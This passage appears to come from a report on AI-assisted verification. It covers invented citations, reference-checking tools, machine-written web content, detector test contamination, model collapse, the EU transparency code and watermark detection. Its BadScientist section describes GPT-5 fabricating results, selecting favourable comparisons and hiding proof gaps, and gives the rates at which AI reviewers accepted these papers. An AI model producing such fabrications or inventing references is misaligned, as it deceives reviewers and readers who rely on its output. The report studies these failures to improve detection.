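The companies' figures aren't obviously inflated. GPTZero found invented references in far fewer NeurIPS papers than Russinovich and colleagues did, perhaps because GPTZero's staff confirmed each one by hand and RefChecker also counts wrong author lists. Nature's 1.6% is a minimum, because the journalists checked only 100 publications and the software had flagged some risk in a few hundred more. If that rate held across all publishing, more than 110,000 publications from 2025 would contain an invalid reference.

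Invented citations are harder to count in court filings. Zhao and colleagues cite reports of invented material in filings, including an admission by a leading New York law firm in April 2026, but give no rate. A rate can't be calculated from a list of known cases, because the list includes only errors that somebody noticed and leaves out the number of filings checked. Zhao and colleagues expect such errors to be more common in legal filings than in science, which has better indexes and more layers of review. This is uncertain for citations of court decisions, because opposing lawyers can look them up and have a strong motive to do so.

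Moderators and journals catch few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers when the Columbia team did its audit.

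### What automated checks catch

Reviewers rarely do the dull work of looking up every title in a bibliography, and software is better suited to it. Each of the 53 NeurIPS papers in GPTZero's results had passed review by three to five experts. Russinovich and colleagues found likely invented references even in award-winning papers, and one large scan cost about four US cents per paper.

Experts in AI can also miss invented citations. Maxim Topaz, who led the Columbia audit, told 林 (*AI催生生物医学科研危机*, 2026) that he once used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked all the references because he knew that chatbots invent them. He still missed one that the chatbot had invented, and learned of it only when a journal editor queried it.

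The main weakness of automated checks is false alarms, which Topaz called the hardest technical problem in the audit. With 97.1 million references, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would have produced about 97,000 of them, 24 times the number of invented references the team reported. The team added several filters and had people review some of the results. In the end, about 91% of the references the system classed as invented really were.

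Less careful checks can mistake many real works for invented ones. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, reported that 17% of 5,514 references in 50 survey papers on AI could not be traced. But 78.5% of those were real works whose details the software had garbled when extracting them from PDF files. Only 48 references, or 0.9% of the total, resembled no known work. İlter has since retitled the paper *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, software flagged 464 possible invented citations, and people confirmed only 30. Seventeen of the 30 came from the 2026 edition of one conference, up from three the year before.

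*GhostCite* (2026) points out that citations are hard to check partly because references come in many formats and no database is complete. Janse van Rensburg (2025) built an AI agent that searches several databases, and it verified 91.7% of the references in published papers from PLOS, a scientific publisher. A person would still have to check the remaining one in twelve or so, most of which are probably genuine.

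Chatbots do worse as checkers. In tests for a tool called CiteAudit, models such as GPT-5.2 caught many invented references but rejected nearly half of the genuine ones, according to The Decoder. Suppose 100 of 10,000 references are invented, and a model flags all of them and half of the genuine ones. It would issue 5,050 warnings, about 2% of them correct.

Comparing several models can help more here than it did with pictures. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined 69,557 citations from ten models and found that agreement among three or more raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%. Models that invent references seldom invent the same one, so agreement is good evidence that a work exists. It is no longer good evidence if the models search the web and all find the same invented entry. Requiring agreement would also discard real but obscure papers that only one model suggests.

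The paper also describes a classifier trained only on the text of each reference. Given one invented and one genuine reference from a model it hadn't seen in training, the classifier gave the invented one the higher score 83% of the time. The most useful clue was that invented references tend to list fewer authors.

The most reliable checks combine software with review by a knowledgeable person. Alison Johnston, who edits a journal of political economy, uses plagiarism software to find references that only partly match published ones, then checks those by hand. She told Nature that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month for fake references. Sometimes a person finds invented references that a publisher's whole process missed. Retraction Watch describes a hospital librarian who found many in a Springer journal article. The author blamed an oversight and supplied a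 new list, which also contained nonexistent works, before sending one with real references.

### Invented results and AI reviewers

A paper can cite only real works and still have invented results. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI reviewers would notice. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote AI research papers without running any experiments, making up the data, graphs and tables. Three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) scored each paper, and the team averaged the scores.

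To set acceptance cutoffs, the team had the same reviewers score 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference that accepted 31.7% of its papers. A cutoff of 7 came closest to reproducing that rate. Real papers that scored above a looser cutoff, 6.67, had at least an even chance of having been accepted by the human reviewers.

| How GPT-5 made the paper convincing | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.67 | At least one reviewer questioned its integrity |
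|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed very large improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Chose only favourable comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Added elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished the presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Hid a gap in a proof | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

Even the least successful tactic did about as well at the stricter threshold as real papers do at the conference. The reviewers also accepted papers they had raised concerns about. o3 raised most of the concerns, but it gave an acceptable score to 26% to 52% of the papers it had questioned, depending on the tactic.

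The team then told the reviewers to look for fabrication, using 50 real papers and 50 invented ones. The share of papers that at least one reviewer questioned rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%. These figures seem to combine real and invented papers, so some of the extra acceptances may have been correct. As a reviewer, o3 flagged 82% of the invented papers but also 45% of the real ones, while GPT-4.1 flagged none of either. When the team asked only whether each paper was fabricated, without requesting a review, o3 flagged 98% of the invented papers and 84% of the real ones.

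Jiang and colleagues recommend accepting a flagged paper only if a senior reviewer overrides the flag. Even with o3's better result, this rule would send almost half of the honest papers to a senior reviewer.

The writer and reviewer models all came from OpenAI, so the experiment doesn't show whether another developer's models would have been harder to fool. Stronger models have since replaced all four. The reviewer models couldn't search the literature, run code or ask for data. Human reviewers often have to take reported results on trust too, and the study didn't test any on the invented papers, so it can't show that people would have done better.

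### An AI-written encyclopedia as a source

A citation to Grokipedia would pass a check that the source exists, because its pages are real. According to Dataconomy, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia mostly on obscure subjects in the Guardian's January 2026 tests, and not on topics where the press had already reported Grokipedia's errors, such as HIV/AIDS and the attack on the US Capitol. But ChatGPT did repeat claims about Richard Evans that the Guardian had already debunked.

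According to The Public's *ChatGPT has started quoting Musk's Grokipedia*, OpenAI replied that it draws on a broad range of public sources and viewpoints, filters out harmful material, and shows users its sources. Showing the source helps readers who know that an AI wrote Grokipedia. xAI responded that the traditional media often spread inaccurate information.

Google's AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini have also cited Grokipedia, according to The Verge's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*. But it remains a minor source. Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the search-marketing company Ahrefs counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, about 70 times as many. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, does credit Grokipedia with finding details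 in obscure parts of the internet.

Errors in Grokipedia can be slow to disappear. In *Grokipedia stories*, Masnick and Moody quote researchers who found that the site had stopped processing suggested edits in April 2026. Users' requests to add SpaceX's stock market launch of 12 June were still pending when the researchers looked. Updates reportedly resumed in September. During those months, a chatbot that cited Grokipedia could have kept repeating an error long after someone had reported it.

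### Why copies don't add up

xAI generates Grokipedia partly from Wikipedia and cites it at the end of many articles, as Fortune (2025) reported at its launch. Ahrefs compared 10,000 pairs of articles on the same topics and found an average similarity in meaning of 0.791, where 1 would be identical. A chatbot that finds the same statement in both encyclopedias may therefore have found one source twice.

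Suppose a page is four times as likely to make a statement if the statement is true as if it is false. If the odds start even, one such page raises the probability that the statement is true to 80%. Each additional independent page multiplies the odds by four, so five pages would raise them to 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. But if four of the pages copied the fifth without checking it, they would have repeated the statement whether or not it was true, so they add no evidence and the probability stays at 80%.

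Shared mistakes can reveal copying. In a study by Simkin and Roychowdhury that Nair describes on a company blog, one misprinted citation appeared 78 times. That many authors would hardly make the same mistake independently, so most must have copied it from each other's reference lists. According to Tay, the same researchers estimated that only about 20% of authors who cite a paper have read it. A verifier could look for identical errors in the pages it finds, but a copied page with no distinctive errors would look like an independent source.

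It is safer to accept a reference as real only after finding the work itself or a publisher's record of it, not just mentions elsewhere. The academic databases OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear to follow this rule, since they don't create entries for references they can't match. Even careful audits sometimes relax it to avoid flagging real references as fake. Zhao and colleagues, for example, accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. The nonexistent paper attributed to Williamson and Piattoeva, which has 43 citations, would probably have passed this test.

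## How much of the web and of test data is machine-made

Estimates of the machine-written share of the web in 2026 range from 10% to 50%, partly because some researchers counted every page in an archive and others counted only new articles. All of them relied on detectors, so each estimate is one model's judgement of text that another model may have written. Unlabelled machine-written text also gets into the data researchers use to test verifiers, where a small amount can badly distort the results.

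### Estimates for 2026

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, the largest count so far, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers also use as training data. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The share was 33% among pages only in English and 17% among pages with no English. It was about 30% on .com sites and 6% on .gov and .edu sites.

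The machine-written share also varied from 12% for sites at the centre of the web's network of links to 27.5% for those at its edge. A verifier looking for evidence on an obscure claim that the big sites haven't covered will probably find more machine-written text than the average suggests.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of AI in 10% of 10,000 English pages from July 2026. The figure was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages have a date, according to the study's methodology.

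*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole websites instead of pages. Because most sites are still human-written, it needed a very low false alarm rate, and combining the scores of 15 pages from each site reduced the rate to 0.12%. It classified 20.9% of the sites that first appeared in its Common Crawl sample in early 2026 as mostly machine-written.

The highest estimate comes from Graphite, a marketing agency. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* classed 49.9% of new English articles in the first quarter of 2026 as mainly AI-generated, from a sample of 55,400 articles published since 2020. An earlier academic estimate, from *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), was that AI had written or helped write about 35% of new websites by mid-2025.

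| Study | Estimate | Detector | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 24% of pages | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for English | 4.5% on English-only pages (Open Pangram) | 27.5% for fully AI-written English text (Open Pangram) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 10% of English pages | Open Pangram | About 1% | No figure |
| He and Govindan | 20.9% of new sites | Binoculars | 0.12% | About 2%, but 100% for several 2026 models |
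| Graphite | 49.9% of new English articles | Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | 1.4% to 1.8% | 0.1% to 2.0% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | 35% of new websites | Pangram v3 | No errors in 20 texts of each length above 50 words | No errors in 20 texts of each length above 50 words |

Open Pangram is the free version of Pangram. Binoculars scores how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. Only Visokay and colleagues corrected their estimate for detector errors. The test of Pangram v3 was too small to establish a low error rate, because a detector that makes no errors on 20 texts could still have an error rate as high as 17%.

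Graphite reports that the machine-written share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that the machine-written share of all pages has been rising faster since then. Both can be true, because if half of new articles are machine-written, the overall share keeps moving towards half as new pages appear and old ones disappear.

Search engines don't seem to filter out much machine-written text. He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025, and 44% of them returned at least one mostly machine-written site in the top ten results. Such sites ranked almost as high as the others. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that 16% of the pages cited across four chatbots were AI-generated, which is hard to reconcile with Graphite's report that AI-generated articles largely don't appear in Google or ChatGPT. Allaham and Diakopoulos also mention that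 reputable news sites block AI companies' crawlers more often than misinformation sites do, which is a possible reason for concern about the quality of the sources chatbots cite.

The figures for pictures are older and come from social media. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found AI imagery in about 25% of top search results on TikTok in Spain, Germany and Poland, and in about 5% of those on Instagram. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) classed 12% of the images in posts on X about the 2024 US election as AI-generated, but only 1% of the texts. The detectors may explain some of that gap, since they do poorly on texts as short as most posts.

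### One model's judgement of another's output

The makers of Open Pangram started with Meta's Llama 3.2 and trained it further on examples that included text from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It is therefore a verifier like the others in this report, and its raw count of flagged pages needs correcting:

machine-written share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

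Suppose a detector flags 20% of all pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of human-written ones. If it catches 72.5% of machine-written pages and misses 27.5%, machine-written pages make up about 23% of the total. If it catches only half of them, they make up about 34%.

Visokay and colleagues measured false alarms on web pages from before 2022, when almost nobody was publishing AI-written pages. Open Pangram, set to flag 1% of human text in a standard test set, flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language, apparently because of website templates. To check that the flagged pages weren't early AI texts, the team ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of them among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

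The catch rate is harder to measure well, because that would take current web pages known to be written by AI. The team used benchmark texts, many of them from 2023 models. It also ran a second detector, Binoculars, on English pages, but in the fitted model Binoculars barely distinguished AI pages from human ones. The 24% estimate therefore depends almost entirely on Open Pangram.

A detector's measured catch rate may not hold for newer models. He and Govindan's method missed about 2% of machine-written sites when they developed it in 2025. In September 2026 the website builder Wix changed its AI tool, and the method then missed all 67 sites that He and Govindan made with the new version. It also missed every test site they made with GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3. Pangram's commercial detector correctly classified a sample of 1,320 pages, half of them from the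 new Wix sites, but using it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. He and Govindan therefore present their 20.9% figure as a minimum.

Even the same detector can give very different results. Visokay and colleagues ran Open Pangram on Common Crawl pages from the summer of 2026 and got a figure of 33% for English. Bestvater and colleagues ran it on Common Crawl pages from the same summer and got 10%. Correcting the 10% for a false alarm rate of 1% and a catch rate of 72.5% would raise it only to about 13%. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text, which were about 42% of the archive. If none of those pages contained AI writing, including them would lower the 33% to 19%. The teams also extracted the text differently and chose different thresholds, which may explain the rest of the gap.

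Agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them used a Pangram detector. Pew Research Center notes that its 35% for dated pages matches Dolezal and colleagues' 35%, but the two could share the same mistakes. Pew also compared Open Pangram with Pangram's commercial model, and they agreed on 96% of pages. Since both classified most pages as human-written, they would have agreed on about 90% by chance. Graphite's results are more reassuring, because detectors from three companies showed the same trend.

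Many texts also have no single author for a detector to identify. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that people and AI now often write articles together. The estimates by Visokay and colleagues and by Dolezal and colleagues include human text revised with AI, while Graphite counts only articles that are mainly machine-written.

None of these figures measures how much of the web is false. Dolezal and colleagues had people check factual claims from each month's sample of websites, and the share that was false did not rise significantly as AI text became more common. They had fewer than three years of monthly samples, so they could have missed a small rise.

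### When some of the "human" texts aren't human

Suppose someone collects 10,000 supposedly human texts to measure false alarm rates, but 5% of them are machine-written. A detector with a true false alarm rate of 0.5% and a catch rate of 90% will flag

- 47.5 of the 9,500 human texts, on average, which are real false alarms
- 450 of the 500 machine-written ones, which are correct but count as false alarms.

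The total is 497.5, so the measured false alarm rate is about 5%, ten times the true one. In general,

measured false alarm rate = (1 − m) × true false alarm rate + m × catch rate

where *m* is the machine-written share of the "human" set. For this detector, an *m* of just 0.56%, or 56 texts in 10,000, would double the measured rate.

Contamination of 5% is realistic. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) found that detectors flagged over 5% of new English Wikipedia articles, at a threshold that flagged 1% of older ones. About 6% of pages collected from .gov sites in August 2026 would have been machine-written. On ordinary English-only pages, a third of which were machine-written, the detector in the example would seem to have a false alarm rate of about 30%.

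A contaminated test can also rank detectors in the wrong order. Suppose a second detector is much worse than the first, wrongly flagging 1% of human texts and catching only 20% of machine-written ones. Its measured false alarm rate on the same 10,000 texts is under 2%, so it appears safer. A developer who adjusts a detector until its measured rate is 1% would also make it worse, because it could then catch at most a fifth of the machine-written texts in the set without exceeding that rate.

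Mislabelled texts do a different kind of damage in training. Suppose a developer trains a detector on 10,000 texts labelled as AI-written and 10,000 labelled as human, but 500 of the texts labelled as human are really AI-written. If those 500 resemble the other AI texts, 95% of the 10,500 texts in that style have the right label, and the detector will still usually recognise the style unless its threshold requires 99% certainty. But if the 500 came from a new model that contributed only 100 of the texts labelled as AI-written, five out of six examples of that model's style are labelled "human", and the detector learns to classify that style as human. The harm would be greatest for models that have become popular on the web since the developer collected its AI examples.

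A detector can also learn to rely on the wrong features of correctly labelled texts. Some collections of AI text still contain a chatbot's opening remarks to the user, like the one in the title of *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper* (2025). A detector trained on such a collection was 99.9% accurate on ordinary test texts. When the researchers altered human-written texts to include such giveaways, it recognised only 12.1% of them as human.

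Picture detectors have the same weakness if the real and AI-made pictures in a collection differ in subject or quality. *REALIS* (2026) built a new collection in which the two groups were closely matched, then processed the pictures in ways that imitate real use. On the hardest test, the best ready-made conventional detector gave an AI-made picture a higher score than a real one 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best detector trained on the new collection did so 75% of the time.

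### Model collapse

The best-known warning about machine-made training data is a 2024 Nature paper by Shumailov and colleagues. They trained a language model, used its output to train the next one, and repeated the process. Over the generations, rare content disappeared and the text eventually became nonsense, a decline they called *model collapse*.

Rare content can be lost because each generation of models learns from a limited sample. If one text in 1,000 mentions some fact, a random sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of leaving it out. A model trained only on that sample can't pass the fact on.

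Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers usually keep their old data. When they kept the human data and added each generation's output to it, the models did not collapse. They also proved this for linear regression, a simple statistical method. If each generation's output replaces the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the newest output is only 1/*i* of what generation *i* learns from and adds 1/*i*² as much error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the error is at most 1.65 times that of the first generation.

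Researchers have since disagreed partly because they define collapse differently. Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) found that even one synthetic item in 1,000 could stop a model from improving as its training set grew, a much milder failure than turning into nonsense. Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions in a 2025 review and concluded that several of the most alarming scenarios are easy to avoid. Dolezal and colleagues (2026) consider it an open question whether models also degrade when they learn from many different models' output, as happens on the web, instead of their own.

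For verifiers, the loss of rare content matters most, because a model can't check an obscure claim against a fact it never learned. But preventing model collapse would not stop a verifier from learning a false statement that another model wrote. A model that is generally fluent and accurate can still repeat an invented citation.

### Leaked answers

A verifier can also do well on a test because its training data overlaps with the test data. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram caught 89.9% of fully AI-written English texts when the test included texts from the collection that had supplied its training data, but 72.5% when those texts were excluded.

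For a chatbot, the leaked answer is often a published fact-check, which it may have learned in training or find by searching during the test. Suppose a test has 100 false claims, and fact-checks are available for 70 of them. If a chatbot correctly judges 95% of those 70 and 50% of the rest, it scores 81.5%. On a new claim nobody has checked, it would be right only half the time.

A chatbot that finds a fact-check is still useful to the person asking. Its score misleads only when someone uses it to predict how well the chatbot will judge a picture in the first hours after an event. To test those early judgments, a tester can ask before any fact-check exists, as Full Fact did, or limit the search to pages from before the fact-check. Turning search off isn't enough if the model finished training after the answers appeared.

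### Ways to get cleaner test data

Archives from before 2022 are the simplest source of human writing. He and Govindan took their human-written sites from a 2014 crawl, and Graphite used articles dated before ChatGPT's release. The date an archive saved a page is more reliable than the date printed on it, because a publisher can backdate an article.

But a false alarm rate measured on pages from 2014 may be too low for 2026, because people's writing has changed and some now use phrases they picked up from chatbots. The rate could also be too high, because models have often memorised well-known old texts, and Binoculars treats very predictable text as machine-written. He and Govindan's method wrongly flagged a site that hosts the Bible for this reason. An old archive also contains no output from current models, so it can't help measure misses.

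Researchers who collect texts at the source don't have to guess where they came from. Visokay and colleagues used one such collection, AITDNA, for which recruited writers produced 95 texts without AI and 258 with a current model, while the researchers recorded how much the model contributed. Open Pangram flagged 94% of the jointly written texts and Binoculars flagged 34%. A test with only fully human and fully AI-written texts would have missed this difference. These collections are small because they are expensive to make, and recruited writers may write differently from people who publish on the web. For photographs, a tester could get original files directly from photographers, along with other evidence that they were at the scene.

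Sealed test sets, whose items and answers stay private, reduce leakage. They don't fix wrong labels, so a sealed set of web pages from 2026 could have as many mislabeled pages as a public one. A tester who checks a chatbot through its developer's website has to send the developer the items, so the set needs new items regularly. Outsiders can't inspect a sealed set, so they have to trust whoever holds it.

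Filtering by marks removes only some of the contamination. In the earlier example of picture checks, the tool flagged 26.6% of AI-made pictures. If a tester used it to clean a supposedly genuine set in which 5% of the pictures were AI-made, 3.7% of the remaining pictures would still be AI-made. The detector with a true false alarm rate of 0.5% would then appear to have a rate of 3.8%, still more than seven times the true rate. Most of the AI-made pictures left in the set would come from generators that leave no readable mark. Few testers could filter text this way, because access to the tools that read its marks is restricted.

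Removing the remaining machine-made items with a forensic detector makes the cleaned set useless for measuring that detector's false alarm rate. The measured rate would be zero whatever the true rate, because the cleaning would have removed every human text that the detector wrongly flags. Using a different detector for the cleaning only partly solves the problem, since it removes the items that both would flag and leaves those that both miss.

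## What verifiers should and should not say about authenticity

A verifier rarely has conclusive evidence, so users depend on how it describes the evidence it has. In 2026, European rules and developers' own instructions began to limit what verifiers may claim from a detection result. Such documents show what companies have promised or recommend, not how well their tools work. For example, Meta promised on its website that its detector could identify cropped images, but the detector missed more than half of them when Reuters tried it.

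### What the EU Code asks for

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark the output of their generators so that software can detect it. The marks and detectors must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. The Act doesn't specify how to do this, so the European Commission asked six independent experts to lead the drafting of a code. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues) sets out one group of measures for companies that provide generators and another for organisations that publish the results.

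The European Commission published the Code on 10 June 2026. According to the Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the legal duty began on 2 August, but systems already on the market had until 2 December. Signing is voluntary. The Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to show compliance, and companies that don't sign must convince national authorities that their own methods are good enough.

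For pictures, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs, the Code generally requires two layers of marking: digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Companies must watermark any plain text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, although according to the Code the result may be less reliable than for a very long text. In the earlier example, a threshold of 2.8 standard deviations missed about half of the marked 200-word passages. A verifier that receives a headline, a quotation or a short social media post can't rely on finding any mark.

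If the public may see a company's AI content, the company must offer the public a free detector for it. The main exception is for text watermark detectors, which companies may restrict to verified experts with a legitimate need because the results can mislead. These experts include regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups. The restriction is supposed to end when more reliable methods exist. The Code's list of examples doesn't include rival AI companies, so a chatbot that retrieves an article will probably still be unable to check it for another company's watermark.

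Where technically feasible, a detector must also tell users whether its result comes from metadata, a watermark, forensic detection or something else. Otherwise, a user who reads "AI-generated" can't tell whether the tool found a watermark with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand or made a forensic guess that is wrong one time in twenty.

Users can ask for a signed copy of the result, with a hash of the file, the name of the detector and the time. The Intercept's reporters had no such copy when Gemini gave them three answers about one White House picture. It would have shown which file the detector examined and what it found, whatever the chatbot then wrote.

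Forensic detection is optional. Bontcheva and colleagues judged it not yet mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements, so companies that offer it may share the results only with experts.

### How detectors are supposed to work together

A chatbot can read any company's C2PA manifest, but it usually can't check for another company's watermark. The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, in at least one of these ways:

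- A *standard access method* lets any checking tool send a query to several companies' detectors and interpret their answers.
- A *signpost* in the content, which anyone can read, identifies the detector to use. The tool then doesn't have to try every company's detector in turn.
- A *shared detector*, run by a group of signatories and open to others, finds the marks of all its members.
- Any other arrangement is acceptable if it connects the signatories' detectors about as well.

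With a standard access method alone, a verifier might have to send a user's private photograph to a dozen companies. A signpost avoids that, but only if it survives cropping and recompression as well as the watermark does. A shared detector is simple to use but covers only the companies that join.

"Not detected" would be a poor reason to call a picture real even if many more AI-made pictures had a readable mark. If that share doubled from 40% to 80% in the earlier example, the chance that an unflagged picture was AI-made would fall only from 24% to 17%.

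The Code sets no minimum detection rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test their tools against internal benchmarks. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, adds that signing it doesn't guarantee compliance, which the authorities still have to assess.

### Who has signed and what they have built

According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed at least one part of the Code by 18 November 2026, and 103 had signed the part for providers. The 103 include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but also the airline Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how much AI content the Code covers. xAI, Midjourney, ByteDance and Alibaba are not on the list. The Act still applies to any generator they offer in the EU, but they haven't promised to connect their detectors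 by February.

OpenAI has built the most verification tools that outsiders can use. Its public checker now accepts PDFs as well as images and audio, and other companies' software can send images and audio to a separate interface. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI's text watermark covers ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU, and that developers building on OpenAI's models can opt in. Text from those developers' products may therefore have no mark. OpenAI's tests showed that editing can weaken the mark. The watermark applies to code as well as prose (Bonk, 2026, *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*).

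Anthropic's file checker is public, but its text detector is in private preview, open only to the expert groups in the Code and to some businesses checking their own Claude output. In August, The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) noted that Anthropic had published no false alarm or miss rates for its watermark. A teacher or editor needs those rates to decide how much a positive result should count.

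Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who used to work at OpenAI, proposed an early text watermark in 2022. According to *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026), he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools.

Indicator and WITNESS found that seven of thirteen companies had no dedicated public detector. California law already required one from any provider with at least a million users in the state, so Indicator said the gaps appeared to breach current law. But the test took place in August, almost four months before the EU's deadline for existing systems, so it can't show how many companies met that deadline.

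Google's SynthID Detector is the closest thing so far to a shared detector, but it reads only SynthID watermarks, and its terms forbid using software to check content in bulk. In May OpenAI said it aimed to support verification across the industry "in the upcoming months", but in November its checker still covered only OpenAI's marks.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic describe a result

*Content provenance*, OpenAI's guide for programmers who use its detection interface, describes a response that gives separate results for a picture's C2PA manifest and SynthID watermark, with no overall verdict. In the guide's example, the manifest is "detected" and trusted, but the watermark is "not_detected". These results are compatible. A trusted manifest means that the picture hasn't changed since OpenAI signed it, so probably either the picture never had a watermark or the detector missed it. A chatbot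 that had to reduce the two results to "AI" or "not AI" would lose that information.

"Detected" also has a narrow meaning for manifests. The manifest must be trusted or valid, name OpenAI as the issuer and record that AI generated the content. If another company signed the picture, the result is "not_detected", even though the response can name that company and report that its manifest is trusted. Software that reads only the outcome would therefore miss trusted credentials from other companies.

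The words "or valid" are also risky because anyone can create a valid manifest with their own certificate, as Nemecek and colleagues showed. A forger could put OpenAI's name in such a certificate and get a "detected" result, unless OpenAI confirms the issuer in some way its guide doesn't mention. It is safer to attribute a picture to OpenAI from its manifest only when the manifest is also "trusted".

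The interface doesn't check audio for C2PA data, and it leaves that result out instead of reporting "not_detected". It rejects recordings longer than 60 seconds and returns an error if a customer sends too many requests. A chatbot that reports a skipped or failed check as "no mark found" gives users false reassurance.

OpenAI tells customers to treat "not_detected" as a lack of evidence, not as proof that a person made the file. It also tells them to use the original file where possible, involve a person in high-stakes decisions, and not infer a prompt, an account or an individual creator from a result. One OpenAI help page describes a detected signal as a sign that OpenAI's tools generated or exported the content, while the public checker refers to content "processed by" those tools. "Processed" is safer because it also covers an edited photograph.

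Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) is similarly cautious about what its watermark can show. The mark can help show that Claude was probably involved in a text, but not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. It also can't identify a user, detect text from another company's AI or confirm that a person wrote something. The document also settles a disagreement in press reports about the method by confirming that the watermark is a version of SynthID-Text.

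Translation leaves much more evidence than proofreading. When Claude translates an essay, it chooses every word, so the translation carries a full watermark even if all the ideas are a person's. When it corrects grammar, it mostly copies the existing text. Suppose it changes 30 words in a 1,000-word essay, and each change contributes the excess score of 0.1 from the earlier example. The average excess over the whole essay is then 0.003. That is about a fifth of a standard deviation, which no detector could distinguish from chance, while a translation of the same length would reach 6.3 standard deviations. A positive result is therefore unlikely to come from a few corrections, but a person may still have written the original.

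Anthropic says that someone with the key can assign a probability that Claude generated a text. Strictly, the watermark test gives the probability that unmarked text would match the key this well by chance. The probability that Claude generated the text also depends on how common Claude's text is among the texts people check, just as the probability that a flagged picture is AI-made depends on the share of AI-made pictures among those checked.

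Only Anthropic has the key, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, an article by the US law firm ArentFox Schiff, points out that this leaves no independent way to confirm a result. The investor Bill Gurley complained that Anthropic would be "judge, jury, and prosecutor". A verifier that relays such a result should name Anthropic's detector as the source instead of presenting the finding as its own.

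### Claims to avoid

| Claim to avoid | Why the evidence doesn't support it | Supportable wording |
|---|---|---|
| "It's real, because it has no AI mark." | Many generators leave no mark, and sharing can remove one. | "I found no signed metadata or OpenAI watermark in this copy. AI could still have made it." |
| "AI made this, because it has a mark." | Someone may have used AI only to retouch a photograph or translate a text. | "This picture has an OpenAI watermark, so OpenAI's tools probably generated or edited it. I can't tell how much they changed." |
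| "It's true, because the signature is valid." | A signature doesn't test the signed statements, and it doesn't cover a caption added later. | "A trusted certificate identifies the signer, and the signed content hasn't changed since. I haven't confirmed where or when the scene took place." |
| "It's not AI, because Google's tool found nothing." | The tool finds only the marks it was built to read. | "Google's detector found no SynthID watermark. It can't recognise most other companies' marks." |
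| "Confirmed: three AI models and five websites agree." | The models may have read the same page, and the websites may have copied one another. | "All five pages repeat one agency report. I found no second source." |
| "This detector is 98% accurate." | The figure depends on the test items and hides two different error rates. | "In a test of 200 human-made and 200 AI-made pictures, it wrongly flagged none and missed 32." |
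| "This person made the fake." | A mark can identify a tool or a signer, but not who typed the prompt. | "This account posted the earliest copy I found. I don't know who made it." |

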